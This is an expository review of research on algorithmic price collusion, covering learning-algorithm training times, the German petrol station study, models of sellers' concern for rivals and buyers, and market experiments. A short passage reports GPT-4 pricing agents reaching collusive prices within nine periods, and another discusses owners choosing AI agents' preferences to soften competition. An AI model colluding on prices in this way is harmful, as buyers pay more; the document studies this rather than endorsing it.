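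### A million periods in calendar time

German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour on average, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. At that pace, a million periods would take 114 years. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites a report that the average price on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018, and even at that rate a million periods would take 19 years. Periods can only be so short, because a seller has to see how a price affects sales before learning from it.

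Q-learning takes so long partly because its table is large. A program that prices at random needs 67,500 periods to try each of the 3,375 cells 20 times. It can't learn to collude during that time, because a rival that also prices at random neither punishes a price cut nor rewards restraint. The programs therefore need many more periods in which both mostly charge the prices they estimate to be best.

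Converting periods into hours also changes what the discount factor δ means. A seller with a δ of 0.95 per hour weights profit a day from now at 29 percent and profit a week from now at almost zero. Real firms are far more patient. But a δ very close to 1 makes the numbers in a Q-learning table large enough to cause numerical problems.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* avoids both difficulties with a newer method called soft actor-critic. One neural network estimates how profitable each price is in each situation, and a second uses these estimates to choose prices. Each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices, whereas a Q-learning program updates only one cell in its table. The programs maximize average profit over time, so they need no discount factor.

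After 50,000 periods in the usual logit market, 100 pairs of these programs had an average Δ of about 0.30. When the researcher forced a program to undercut for one period, it gained nothing in 36 percent of tests and typically a few hundredths of a percent in the rest.

These figures are weaker evidence of collusion than they may seem. Two sellers that picked prices at random from the same range would reach a Δ of about 0.40. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash price, 41 percent of undercuts were already unprofitable, probably because undercutting a competitive price gains little. The punishment mentioned earlier is better evidence, since it appeared in every run where undercutting was unprofitable at the end of training.

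Another method, proximal policy optimization, raised Δ above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods. But its programs charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so they had not learned to punish price cuts.

The table converts these training times into calendar time. The last row gives the full length of a run in Fish and colleagues' language-model experiments.

| Sellers | Periods | One price change an hour | One every ten minutes |
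|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1,000,000 | 114 years | 19 years |
| Soft actor-critic | 50,000 | 6 years | 11 months |
| Proximal policy optimization | 5,000 | 7 months | 5 weeks |
| Language models | 300 | 13 days | 2 days |

In the GPT-4 example described earlier, both sellers charged 1.80 by the ninth period, with no practice beforehand. The objection that collusion takes too long to learn therefore does not apply to language models, though it is strong against Q-learning programs that start with no prior knowledge.

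### Prices when exploration never stops

In most of the simulations, exploration fades out and the programs keep whatever prices they have reached. Real firms' programs may have to keep exploring, because a program that stops can't adapt when demand or a rival's behavior changes.

In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2026) study Q-learning programs that have no memory of past prices and never stop exploring. In their markets, the cheaper seller gets every buyer. Without exploration, the two programs can get stuck at any price on the grid, much as Asker and colleagues found. But Xu and Zhao prove that if the programs keep exploring, the share of time they spend away from the Nash price in the long run approaches zero as the exploration rate does.

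A single experiment with a lower price can move the sellers away from any price above the Nash price. Once they have fully settled at the Nash price, they leave it only if both experiment at about the same time, which is much rarer. Prices could still cycle without settling there, because after an undercut the sellers often take turns undercutting each other until the price is so low that both jump back up. But Xu and Zhao show that whenever a program adopts a price and later abandons it, its estimate of what that price will earn has fallen. Over many cycles, the estimates for all the higher prices can fall below what the Nash price is sure to earn.

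Exploration can also undo this progress. Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for one buyer who will pay up to 1, and δ is 0.9. Both charge 1 and each makes half the sales, so each earns 0.5 per period, which is worth 5 in the long run. One of them now tries a price of 0.1 and earns 0.1. The update rule assumes that it will return to its best price in the next period, so the estimate for 0.1 moves towards

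$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.6$$

That is a reasonable value for a single experiment, but a seller that kept charging 0.1 would earn only 0.1 per period, worth 1 in the long run. If the program later adopts this price, it will lower the estimate, but another experiment from a high price can raise it again. A lower δ makes the error smaller. With a δ of 0.5, the estimate would move towards 0.6, and the true value would be 0.2.

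Xu and Zhao therefore describe the path to the Nash price as a random walk, in which some experiments move the programs closer and others move them further away. The expected time to reach that price grows roughly in proportion to the distance if steps forward are more likely than steps back, and exponentially if steps back are more likely. A higher δ lengthens the path and makes steps back more likely, so the time grows faster than exponentially as δ rises. In the simulations, the programs reached the Nash price in a reasonable time when just one of the two was prevented from trying unprofitable prices.

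So high prices among these programs are temporary in theory, but if the programs are patient, those prices could last longer than any real market does. The proof also requires programs to keep trying prices that look bad. If a program tries prices with low estimates much less often, high prices are harder to escape.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, also let exploration continue forever, but their programs remember the last round and play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Such programs never settle on one strategy, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time the programs spend in cooperative strategies.

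The main cooperative strategy is win-stay, lose-shift, which also appeared in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues. Meylahn and Schäfer predict whether the programs will spend more time in it than in constant defection by comparing how easily chance can push them out of each. A program changes its strategy when random fluctuations reverse the order of its estimates for cooperating and defecting, which is most likely in the situation where the two estimates are closest.

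Suppose each player gets 0.8 if both cooperate and 0.1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. If both always defect, a player that cooperates once loses 0.1, so the gap between the estimates is 0.1. If both follow win-stay, lose-shift, a player that defects after mutual cooperation gains 0.2 at once and loses 0.7 in the next round, so the gap is $0.7\delta - 0.2$. The cooperative strategy has the larger gap if δ is above 0.43. This calculation ignores the effect of exploration on payoffs. Including it raises the threshold to 0.54 if the players choose at random 10 percent of the time, and to 0.71 if they do so 20 percent of the time.

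Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with 200 million rounds per run. They scored its predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and a rule that always makes the same prediction gets at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether both players would mostly defect, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether both would mostly cooperate. In many cases where it predicted cooperation, one player often cooperated while the other defected, and each player spent about equal time in each role.

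Continued exploration therefore doesn't have to end cooperation between programs that can respond to each other's last move. Programs without memory can't respond this way, which may explain why Xu and Zhao reach the opposite result. But a two-action game is much simpler than a market with many prices, and 200 million hourly price changes would take almost 23,000 years. Meylahn and Schäfer say their result does not yet amount to algorithmic collusion, because firms would also need a reason to use these programs.

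### A moving target

Exploration matters more than it would in an unchanging market because each program's best price depends on its rival's strategy, which changes as the rival learns. Each program is therefore learning from profits it earned against earlier versions of the other.

In the market simulated by Calvano and colleagues, a program that prices at random returns to each cell about once every 3,375 periods. At a learning rate of 0.15, an old estimate still has about half its weight after four more visits. If prices change every hour, those four visits take about a year and a half. By then the rival may behave quite differently, and costs or demand may have changed.

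A common reply to the objection about training time is that a firm could train its program in a simulation and then use it in the market, avoiding the wait and the cost of random prices. This works only if the program can handle rivals it did not train against. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) tested this in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. They trained pairs of Q-learning programs in logit markets with different costs, which took more than two million rounds on average. By the end, the average Δ was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the market. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other typically punished it.

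They then switched off learning and paired programs from different training runs in a market with the same costs and demand. Average profits dropped to about the Nash level and stayed there no matter how long the programs played. This collapse was more complete than the one Calvano and colleagues found when they switched the programs' partners.

In another test, the new rival also had a different cost from the one in training. Eschenbaum and colleagues set up demand so that competitive and joint-monopoly profits were the same at every cost level, which made the problem easier. Δ still fell by 72 percent on average. It stayed higher when the costs were further apart, but mainly because the lower-cost seller made large profits, which wasn't a sign of shared restraint.

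The programs had adapted too closely to their training partners. Two pairs could reach the same high price and still respond very differently to a price cut. When a program from one pair met a program from the other, each responded in ways the other had not learned to handle, and prices often settled at a different level.

When the programs could keep learning in the new market, Δ eventually returned to a fairly high level, even without further exploration. But this again took so many rounds that Eschenbaum and colleagues think it is unlikely to be feasible in practice. Offline training therefore saves time only if what the programs learn also works against new rivals.

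They found one way to achieve this, which was to let each program see only its own last price. In markets with higher costs, these programs learned to set high prices and kept them against new rivals. But a program that can't see its rival's price can't punish an undercut, at least while its learning is switched off. The programs carried their high prices over to the new market, where a rival could have undercut them without retaliation.

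### Learning rules that price competitively

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* questions whether Q-learning is the right model of pricing software, because it adapts slowly when a market changes and there is no evidence that firms use it widely. The paper instead tests simpler *bandit* algorithms, which track how well each price has performed and do not store what the rival charged. They need data only on the seller's own profits and are easier to use with large numbers of products.

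Two sellers chose from about 20 prices for 250,000 periods in five markets, some with unequal costs or demand. The paper ran every combination of four algorithms ten times in each market. Three of the algorithms settled close to the Nash price when they faced a copy of themselves:

- ε-greedy, which usually charges the price with the best record and sometimes picks one at random;
- Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible profit for each price and charges the price with the highest draw;
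- Exp3, which gradually gives more probability to prices that have earned more.

The exception was Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to the estimated profit of prices it has rarely tried and charges the price with the highest total. Two copies of UCB often kept prices high, but the results varied so much between runs that a firm could not have relied on them. The effect was also much weaker with more than three sellers. When UCB faced a different algorithm, prices were at or only slightly above the Nash level.

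A seller can therefore pursue profit with a standard learning method and still charge a competitive price. But none of these four algorithms can respond directly to a rival's last price, so the experiments do not test whether punishment could keep prices high. They are evidence against the idea that learning programs generally come to charge high prices, but not against the theory that patient sellers can collude when they can retaliate.

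### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) is the first empirical study of how pricing software affects competition. It is based on detailed price data from petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017.

The data did not show which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from structural breaks, meaning dates when a station's behavior changed abruptly on measures associated with algorithmic pricing. For example, a station that suddenly starts changing its price many more times a day has probably installed software. Most of the breaks occurred around when the software became widely available, which supports the method, but it could still misclassify a station that changed its pricing for some other reason.

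Simply comparing stations with and without software would also be misleading, because stations may be more likely to buy it where they already expect margins to rise. Those margins would then have risen without the software. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption at a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A decision at headquarters affects stations across the country, so it should depend less on conditions in any one town.

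Adoption raised margins only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if both adopted. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* puts that increase at almost a third and reports no significant change when only one station adopted. The percentage increase in the price is much smaller than in the margin. If a station makes 9 cents on a litre, raising its margin by a third adds 3 cents to the price.

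This pattern makes it less likely that the software raised margins innocently, simply by predicting demand better. If it had, stations without competitors should have benefited too, and so should a station whose competitor had no software. The increase seems to depend on how the stations' prices affect each other. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, conclude cautiously in a summary article with the same title that adoption "may have softened competition".

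Margins rose gradually over a couple of years. With hourly price changes, two years is about 17,500 periods, less than 2 percent of the million that Q-learning needs. If the stations' programs learned to keep prices high, they must have used a faster method or been trained beforehand. The delay doesn't show that the programs did the learning. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* notes that it matches the delay Byrne and de Roos found when human petrol retailers colluded. Perhaps the German managers took two years to learn how to use the software, or to notice that price cuts no longer won them many customers.

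Several mechanisms would fit the results. The programs might have learned to punish undercutting, or they might have become stuck at high prices by mistake. Software that matches a rival's price within minutes could also make undercutting pointless without learning anything, much as in Stigler's account of cartels that detect and match price cuts. Clark and Ershov also discuss the possibility that a software supplier acts as a hub for coordination among the firms that use its product. To tell these mechanisms apart, researchers would need to find out what the software does, for instance by forcing one station to cut its price and recording how the other station's program responds.

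The study also did not measure how much station owners cared about one another. But buying pricing software probably didn't make them care more, so greater concern for rivals is unlikely to explain the rise in margins.

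## Concern for rivals and concern for everyone affected

Selfish sellers can keep prices high, but concern for others could still change what sellers charge. Concern for rivals pushes a seller's price up, while concern for buyers pushes it down. If a seller cares about both, its price depends on how much a price rise helps rivals and how much it hurts buyers.

### Prices when sellers care about others

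The two-seller market used earlier to explain Friedman's strategy is simple enough to work this out. The sellers have no costs, and seller $i$ sells $q_i = 1 - p_i + 0.5\,p_j$. Suppose that each seller now maximizes

$$\pi_i + \alpha\,\pi_j + \gamma\,CS$$

where $\pi_i$ is its own profit, $\pi_j$ its rival's profit and $CS$ the consumer surplus, which is the most that buyers would have paid for their purchases minus what they do pay.

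If seller $i$ raises its price slightly, its own profit changes by $q_i - p_i$ per unit of price, because it earns more on each sale but makes fewer sales. Its rival gains $0.5\,p_j$ from the customers who switch. Buyers lose $q_i$, because they pay more for everything they still buy from seller $i$. The seller has found its best price when these effects, weighted by its concern for each party, add up to zero:

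$$(q_i - p_i) + 0.5\,\alpha\,p_j - \gamma\,q_i = 0$$

When both sellers have the same weights, they charge the same price $p$ and each sells $1 - 0.5p$. Substituting and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1-\gamma}{1 - 0.5\alpha + 0.5(1-\gamma)}$$

| Sellers | α | γ | Price in a single round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalistic | −0.5 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Care somewhat about the rival | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
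| Care about the rival as much as themselves | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Care somewhat about buyers | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Care somewhat about both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Care fully about the rival and somewhat about buyers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Care fully about both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the sellers care fully about each other and not at all about buyers, they charge the joint-monopoly price of 1, even if they will never meet again. If they also care fully about buyers, they give the product away, which is efficient here because it costs nothing to make.

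Sellers with an α of 1 (concern for the rival) and a γ of 0.5 (concern for buyers) charge the same price as selfish sellers. The two concerns cancel out whenever γ is half of α, because at a price of 0.67, a small price rise costs buyers twice as much as it earns the rival. A seller that cares equally about the rival and buyers therefore charges less than a selfish one.

People with the same score in a dictator game could therefore charge very different prices. Two sellers who both put a weight of 0.5 on a stranger's payoff would charge 0.80 if they applied that weight only to each other and 0.40 if they applied it only to their customers.

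However, caring equally about everyone does not always remove the motive to collude. Suppose both weights are 0.25. Each seller charges 0.60 when it decides alone, but each would prefer that they both charge 0.75, which is above the selfish price of 0.67. If they were patient enough, they could keep the price at 0.75 by threatening to return to 0.60. The price they would choose together falls below the selfish price only when both weights exceed one third.

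The size of the effect also depends on the market. If the products were identical, a seller that undercut its rival by a penny would gain about half the total profit and its rival would lose the same amount, so any seller with an α below 1 would undercut. In a single round, the price would fall to cost even if both sellers had an α of 0.9.

### Sympathy, expectations and relative profit

The economist Francis Edgeworth wrote down an objective of this kind in 1881. He imagined two people negotiating a contract, each valuing their own utility plus the other's utility weighted by a "coefficient of effective sympathy". As sympathy grows, the range of contracts they might settle on narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility. Edgeworth expected this sympathy in family life, and perhaps one day in politics, but doubted that it mattered much in war and trade.

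In Edgeworth's example, the two people negotiating are the only ones affected, so their mutual sympathy is good for everyone involved. Two sellers who sympathize only with each other also maximize their combined payoff, but at the expense of buyers.

Cyert and DeGroot applied a similar idea to competing firms in 1973 and called the weight a "coefficient of cooperation". But the behaviour it describes need not come from goodwill. *A Note on the Equivalence of the Conjectural Variations Solution* (Escrihuela-Villar, 2015) shows that in a symmetric market where firms choose quantities, a model with this coefficient can give the same outcome as a "conjectural variations" model. In a conjectural variations model, each firm cares only about its own profit but expects its rivals to react in a certain way when it changes its output.

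In the two-seller example, too, a selfish seller that expects its rival to match half of any price change will charge 0.80, the same as a seller with an α of 0.5. A researcher who estimated α from prices alone could therefore mistake this expectation for a disposition. Shared ownership can have a similar effect. If one investment fund owns both sellers, a manager who serves the fund will put weight on the other seller's profit without caring about its staff.

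Some pay schemes instead reward executives for outperforming competitors, which pushes α below zero. A manager who cares only about the difference between the two firms' profits has an α of −1. Two such managers would charge 0.50, well below the Nash price for selfish sellers, and buyers would benefit.

### Temptation and punishment

When sellers meet repeatedly, concern for rivals also affects how easily they can sustain a high price by threatening retaliation. Suppose γ is zero and both sellers try to keep the price at 1. As before, if either undercuts, both return to the single-round price forever.

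When two sellers with an α of 0.5 both charge 1, each earns 0.5 and values the outcome at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A seller that undercuts does best by charging 0.875, a smaller cut than a selfish seller would make. It then earns 0.547 while its rival earns 0.4375, and it values this outcome at 0.766. Undercutting therefore gains it only 0.016, a quarter of what a selfish seller would gain.

The punishment is also weaker. After an undercut, both charge 0.80 instead of 0.67, and each earns 0.48. Each seller values this at 0.72, so the punishment costs it 0.03 per period. Undercutting does not pay if the discount factor δ is at least 0.016/(0.016 + 0.030), or about 0.34. For any α shared by both sellers, the threshold is

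$$\delta = \frac{(3-\alpha)^2}{(3-\alpha)^2 + 8(1+\alpha)}$$

The table compares four pairs of sellers. In the last row, only one seller cares about the other. The gain, loss and δ in that row are for the selfish seller, who is harder to deter.

| Sellers | Price after an undercut | Gain from undercutting | Loss per period afterwards | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rivalistic (α = −0.5) | 0.57 | 0.141 | 0.046 | 0.75 |
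| Both selfish | 0.67 | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.53 |
| Both concerned (α = 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.030 | 0.34 |
| One concerned, one selfish | 0.76 and 0.69 | 0.063 | 0.024 | 0.72 |

Concern for each other makes collusion easier here because it reduces the temptation by three quarters but the punishment by less than half. Rivalistic sellers need more patience than selfish ones because undercutting is more than twice as attractive to them and, although their price war is fiercer, each takes some comfort in the other's losses. At an α of −1, the threshold reaches 1, so no amount of patience is enough. Two managers who care only about beating each other are tied whether they collude or fight, so a price war cannot deter either from undercutting.

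Duffy and Muñoz-García (2012), in *Patience or Fairness?*, reach a similar conclusion for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where concern for fairness substitutes for patience. In a market with δ at 0.4, two sellers with an α of 0.5 could keep the price at 1, but two selfish sellers could not. At the δ of 0.95 that experimenters usually choose, selfish sellers are already patient enough to do so.

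### When kindness undermines cooperation

Concern for others can make cooperation harder. In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish a betrayal. Altruists are also easy to exploit, which can leave everyone in a group worse off.

Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, separates the ways in which altruism weakens punishment. He imagines an island where people drink beer in adjoining gardens. Anyone who finishes a bottle can walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden, and the others can threaten to throw their own bottles at anyone who litters. More altruistic islanders are less tempted to litter, but they are also less willing to throw a bottle at an offender. Some punishments also bother an altruistic offender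 less, such as a fine that goes to people whose welfare the offender values. Povey finds that, under fairly general assumptions, the islanders can no longer keep the island entirely free of litter once altruism is high enough.

The pricing example leaves out part of this problem, because charging the single-round price is always in a seller's own interest. To test whether reluctance to punish changes the result, suppose instead that the sellers respond to an undercut by charging a very low price for one period and then return to 1. If either refuses to take part, they repeat the punishment. Two selfish sellers can make this work at a δ of 0.28 by charging 0.33 in the punishment period. Sellers with an α of 0.5 punish more gently, but they also need less deterring, so a punishment price of 0.60 is enough and the threshold is only 0.13.

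Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, works out when the effect Bernheim and Stark describe would dominate. Two players repeatedly give each other gifts. A gift of size $a$ is worth $a$ to the recipient and costs the giver $c(a)$. If either player gives too little, both permanently return to what they would give without the threat of punishment. Altruism makes cooperation harder if it reduces the punishment by a larger percentage than it reduces the temptation to give too little. This happens when the cost of giving rises very slowly at first, because even slightly altruistic players then give a lot without any threat and have less to lose if cooperation ends.

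Suppose a gift of size $a$ costs the giver $a^4$. Selfish players give nothing without a threat, and they need a discount factor δ of at least 0.25 to sustain the most efficient gifts, of 0.63. Players who put a weight of 0.25 on each other's payoffs would give 0.40 even without a threat, which already secures 79 percent of the gains from cooperation. Altruism cuts their temptation to give less than the efficient amount by about half, but it cuts the punishment for doing so by almost three quarters, so the δ they need rises to 0.37. At a δ of 0.3, therefore, selfish players could sustain the efficient gifts but these mildly altruistic players could not. If the cost is $a^2$ instead, more altruism always lowers the δ needed.

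Nakao also cites field studies of group lending, in which neighbours vouch for each other's loans. In Thailand, groups with closer ties repaid less reliably. A similar scheme failed in nineteenth-century Ireland, and one explanation is that close neighbours would not threaten defaulters. These studies suggest that the problem also occurs in practice, although borrowers with close ties may differ from others in ways besides altruism.

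In the linear pricing market, mutual concern lowers the threshold for every price up to the joint-monopoly price. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 increases the price after an undercut, which weakens the punishment, but it reduces the temptation to undercut by more. The effect that Bernheim and Stark describe outweighs the reduced temptation when only one firm cares about the other.

Suppose one seller has an α of 0.5 and the other is selfish. The selfish seller gains as much from undercutting as it would against a selfish rival, but the price war that follows is milder because the considerate seller charges 0.76. The selfish seller earns 0.476 per period in that war, almost as much as the 0.5 it would earn by colluding. To stop it from undercutting a price of 1, δ must be at least 0.72, compared with 0.53 if both sellers were selfish. So collusion at this price is easiest when both sellers are considerate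 and hardest when only one is.

### A selfish owner may want a considerate manager

When the considerate seller in that example competes with a selfish seller in a single round, it earns 0.4447, slightly more than the 0.4444 it would earn if it were selfish too. Its concern makes it charge more, and its rival responds by raising its own price from 0.67 to 0.69. Both sellers benefit, the rival more than the considerate one.

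An owner who cares only about profit might therefore want a manager who cares about the rival. If the rival's manager is selfish, the owner does best with a manager whose α is about 0.26. If both owners choose managers to maximize their own profit, each picks one with an α of one third. The managers then charge 0.75 and the collusion index Δ is 0.44, even though the managers interact only once and neither owner cares about the other.

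Economists call this *strategic delegation*. In the model in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987), owners first choose how to pay their managers, and then the managers compete, each knowing how the other is paid. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) likewise finds that delegation makes price competition look more collusive.

Fershtman and Judd study contracts that base a manager's pay on the firm's own profit and sales revenue, not on the rival's profit. When managers set prices, the owners penalize sales. If each unit costs 0.20 to make in the linear market, each owner does best with a contract that makes the manager act as if it cost 0.28. The price rises from 0.80 to 0.85, and the owners capture about a third of the extra profit from joint monopoly. The managers are only responding to their pay, though an observer might think they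 were going easy on each other.

Fershtman and Judd leave the rival's profit out of managers' pay partly because a firm knows its own figures better than a competitor's. They also point out that paying managers to increase a competitor's profit might be illegal, since it would so clearly help firms collude.

When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the result is reversed. A firm produces less if it knows its rival's manager is aggressive, so both owners want aggressive managers and reward them for sales. Suppose two firms face a market price of 10 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. If both managers maximize profit, the price is 4 and each firm earns 9. Under the contracts the owners choose, the price falls to 2.80 and each firm earns 6.48. Buyers gain and both owners are worse off, even though each acted in its own interest. A profit motive can therefore lead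 owners to choose either softer or more aggressive managers, depending on how their firms compete.

Strategic delegation also depends on the rival knowing the manager's incentives. If an owner secretly hires a manager who charges 0.71 while the rival stays at 0.67, the owner earns 0.442, less than with a selfish manager. Fershtman and Judd expect managers who compete for long enough to learn each other's incentives, and note that owners want these incentives known. In their quantity-setting model, the advantage of delegation disappears with many firms, and owners tell their managers simply to maximize profit.

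Software could make strategic delegation easier. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that an owner can shape a human agent's preferences only within limits, but could in principle choose an AI agent's preferences fairly freely. They describe a "preference selection game" in which people choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain with each other. They worry that this could lead to a race to the bottom in which the agents destroy much of the value they are bargaining over. In price competition between sellers, the calculations above suggest that the agents would compete less aggressively and buyers would pay higher prices.

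Current language models may be hard to adjust. Hadfield and Koh cite work that questions whether they have stable preferences that developers can steer. But a firm could instead choose a model that already tends to price less aggressively, much as Fershtman and Judd note that owners can hire people known to have the right inclination instead of writing it into a contract. Any concern the model had for rivals would then be part of the firm's pursuit of profit.

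## Whether prosocial people collude more in market experiments

According to the model in the previous section, concern for rivals raises prices and concern for buyers lowers them. Economists have looked for both effects in experiments where people, mostly students, play sellers for small sums of money. Most of these experiments simulate the buyers, as Haucap, Heldman and Rau (2022) point out in *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities*. Rivals are then the only other people a seller's price can help or hurt, so concern for others can only mean concern for rivals.

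### Entrants picked for their rivalry

Competition authorities like a market to have a "maverick", an unusually aggressive firm. When T-Mobile Austria bought the mobile operator tele.ring, for example, the European Commission required it to sell major tele.ring assets to a competitor because tele.ring had cut prices so actively. Engel and Ockenfels (2020), in *Maverick*, asked whether a seller's personality alone could produce such aggressive competition.

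The 88 participants, most of them students, first made 32 choices about money that measured their social value orientation. In one choice, they could take 354 units and give a stranger 354, or take 397 and give the stranger 304. Anyone who chose the equal split gave up 43 units so that the stranger gained 50, which implies a concern for the other person (α) of at least 0.86. About 14 percent of participants were rivalistic overall, 31 percent were selfish and 56 percent were prosocial to some degree.

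A few days later, participants played in markets of three. Sellers had no costs and each chose how much to sell, and the price was 100 minus the total quantity. Two sellers competed for ten rounds while the third watched, and then all three competed for another ten. The entrant was one of the nine most rivalistic participants in nine markets, a selfish participant in 11, and one of the most prosocial participants in another 11. Nobody was told how the entrants had been picked.

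On average, the type of entrant made no difference. Sellers produced close to the Nash quantity, which is 33 units each with two sellers and 25 each with three. Engel and Ockenfels found a difference only when they accounted for how the first two sellers had behaved before the third entered. The table shows their regression's predictions for a market in which those two had colluded perfectly. With three sellers, the Nash price is 25 and the joint-monopoly price is 50.

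| Entrant | Units per seller | Price | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 18.4 | 45 | 0.96 |
| Selfish | 22.2 | 33 | 0.56 |
| Rivalistic | 22.1 | 34 | 0.57 |

Collusion survived almost completely when a prosocial seller entered the market, but not when a selfish or rivalistic one did. Engel and Ockenfels present this as evidence that rivalistic people make markets more competitive. They do compared with prosocial people, but selfish entrants lowered the price just as much. An entrant who expects the other two to sell 18.75 units each earns the most by selling about 31, so they can break up the collusion without any desire to beat the others.

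There is some evidence that the original sellers gave way to rivalistic entrants in particular. Over the first nine rounds after entry, they sold about 2.4 units less than their earlier behaviour predicted, although the effect is not statistically significant if the last round is included. Pairs that had previously chosen steady, similar quantities did not give way.

The effect of a rivalistic entrant disappeared if the first two sellers had each been selling more than 31 units, a threshold still slightly below the Nash quantity. These estimates are imprecise because each group had only about ten markets. All but one of the rivalistic participants were only mildly rivalistic, so we can't learn much from the experiment about people who would pay a lot to see a competitor lose.

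About two thirds of the original sellers had positive scores. If both sellers in a pair had put a weight of 0.25 on the other's profit, each would have sold about 31 units even in a single round. In the first ten rounds, sellers sold almost 34 units on average. Most of the sellers were willing to give money to a stranger in the allocation task, but as a group they showed no restraint towards a competitor.

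### People who vote for a cartel

Perhaps cartels work partly because the people who join them are less competitive to begin with. *Is Voting for a Cartel a Sign of Cooperativeness?* (2021) tested this with 362 participants recruited online. In groups of three, each participant picked a number from 1 to 50. Whoever picked the lowest number won that many points, worth 3 cents each, and the others got nothing. The game models price competition between sellers of identical products, and in a single round the Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 1.

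Participants first played once without any agreement. They then played with new partners and voted on whether to agree to all pick 50. The agreement needed two of three votes and was not binding. To mimic a cartel fine, it carried a 20 percent chance that the whole group would earn nothing.

The 183 participants who voted for the agreement had picked 21.7 on average in the first game, and the 179 who voted against it had picked 19.7. The difference is not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from no difference to about four points, which rules out a big difference.

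People can pick a high number in this game out of self-interest rather than goodwill, because someone who expects the others to pick 40 can pick 39 and take everything. The experimenter therefore also asked participants what they thought the others would pick. Supporters of the agreement expected slightly higher numbers than opponents did, but both groups picked 4.9 less than they expected from the others, on average.

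The agreement itself had a much larger effect. Participants picked 41 on average if their group had an agreement and 23 if it did not, even though breaking the agreement carried no penalty. Supporters responded more strongly, picking 45 under an agreement while opponents picked 36. An opponent whose group had an agreement could work out that both of the others had voted for it, while a supporter could be sure of only one other vote. Opponents therefore had more reason to expect high numbers from the others, yet they picked lower ones. Voting for a cartel predicted whether people would stick to it, but did little to predict how they would price without one.

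### When a real person bears the loss

Cotten, Li and Santore (2020), in *Social Preferences and Collusion*, had pairs of sellers repeatedly choose quantities in two versions of the same market. In one, a participant played the consumer and earned money only if the sellers did not collude. In the other, the consumer was a "robot". Sellers chose collusive quantities less often and made lower profits when the consumer was a person.

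The sellers had the same opportunities to retaliate in both versions, so patience and strategic skill can't explain the difference. Concern for the consumer is the natural explanation, though sellers may also have cared how they looked to that person. The comparison shows that having a human victim reduces collusion on average, but it doesn't show whether the sellers who refrained from colluding would score as more prosocial than the others.

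Haucap and colleagues looked at which people hold back. They ran an online experiment with 382 people from a German university's pool of student participants. Two active players each chose a high or a low price, once, while a third player had no choice to make. The active players received these amounts in euros:

| | Other chooses high | Other chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses high** | 14 | 8 |
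| **Player chooses low** | 16 | 10 |

In one version, the third player always received €6. In the other, the third player's payment fell to €3 if both active players chose the high price, much as buyers are worse off when sellers form a cartel.

A player who expects the other to choose the high price gives up €2 by choosing it too, and the other gains €6. This is worthwhile if α, the weight the player puts on other people's payoffs, is at least one third. In the harmful version, the same choice also costs the third player €3, so a player who cares equally about both of the others needs an α of at least two thirds. Someone with an α of 0.5 would therefore choose the high price in the harmless version and the low price in the harmful one.

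In the harmless version, 52 percent of players chose the high price, compared with 38 percent in the harmful one. When both players choose the high price, they earn €8 more in total than when both choose the low price, and the third player loses only €3, so colluding makes the group better off overall even in the harmful version. Real cartels usually cost buyers more than they earn for sellers, so someone who cares about everyone has a stronger reason to stay out of them.

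Most of the drop came from women. The share of women who chose the high price fell from 52 percent when it was harmless to 32 percent when it was harmful, while the share of men fell from 51 to 46 percent. The gap between women and men in the harmful version was only weakly significant. It was no longer significant when participants played again knowing their partner's gender and age, because men then chose the high price less often, especially when paired with a woman.

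Haucap and colleagues also measured how prone participants were to guilt and shame, using questions about everyday situations. In the harmful version, 52 percent of the women with lower scores chose the high price, compared with 22 percent of those with higher scores. In the harmless version, the scores did not predict choices. Proneness to guilt and shame, which most people would call prosocial, therefore made collusion less likely, but only when there was a victim.

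The participants also completed a social value orientation task. Haucap and colleagues combined the result with a measure of patience, so its separate effect is unknown. Players who scored as more individualistic and patient were more likely to choose the high price in the harmful version. Engel and Ockenfels found the reverse in collusive markets, where the most prosocial entrants did the most to keep prices high. No participant in those markets lost money when prices stayed high.

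Beliefs mattered more than any of these traits. Players who expected the other player to choose the high price were over 40 percentage points more likely to choose it themselves. Some of this may be rationalization, since they reported their expectations after making their choice and earned nothing for being right.

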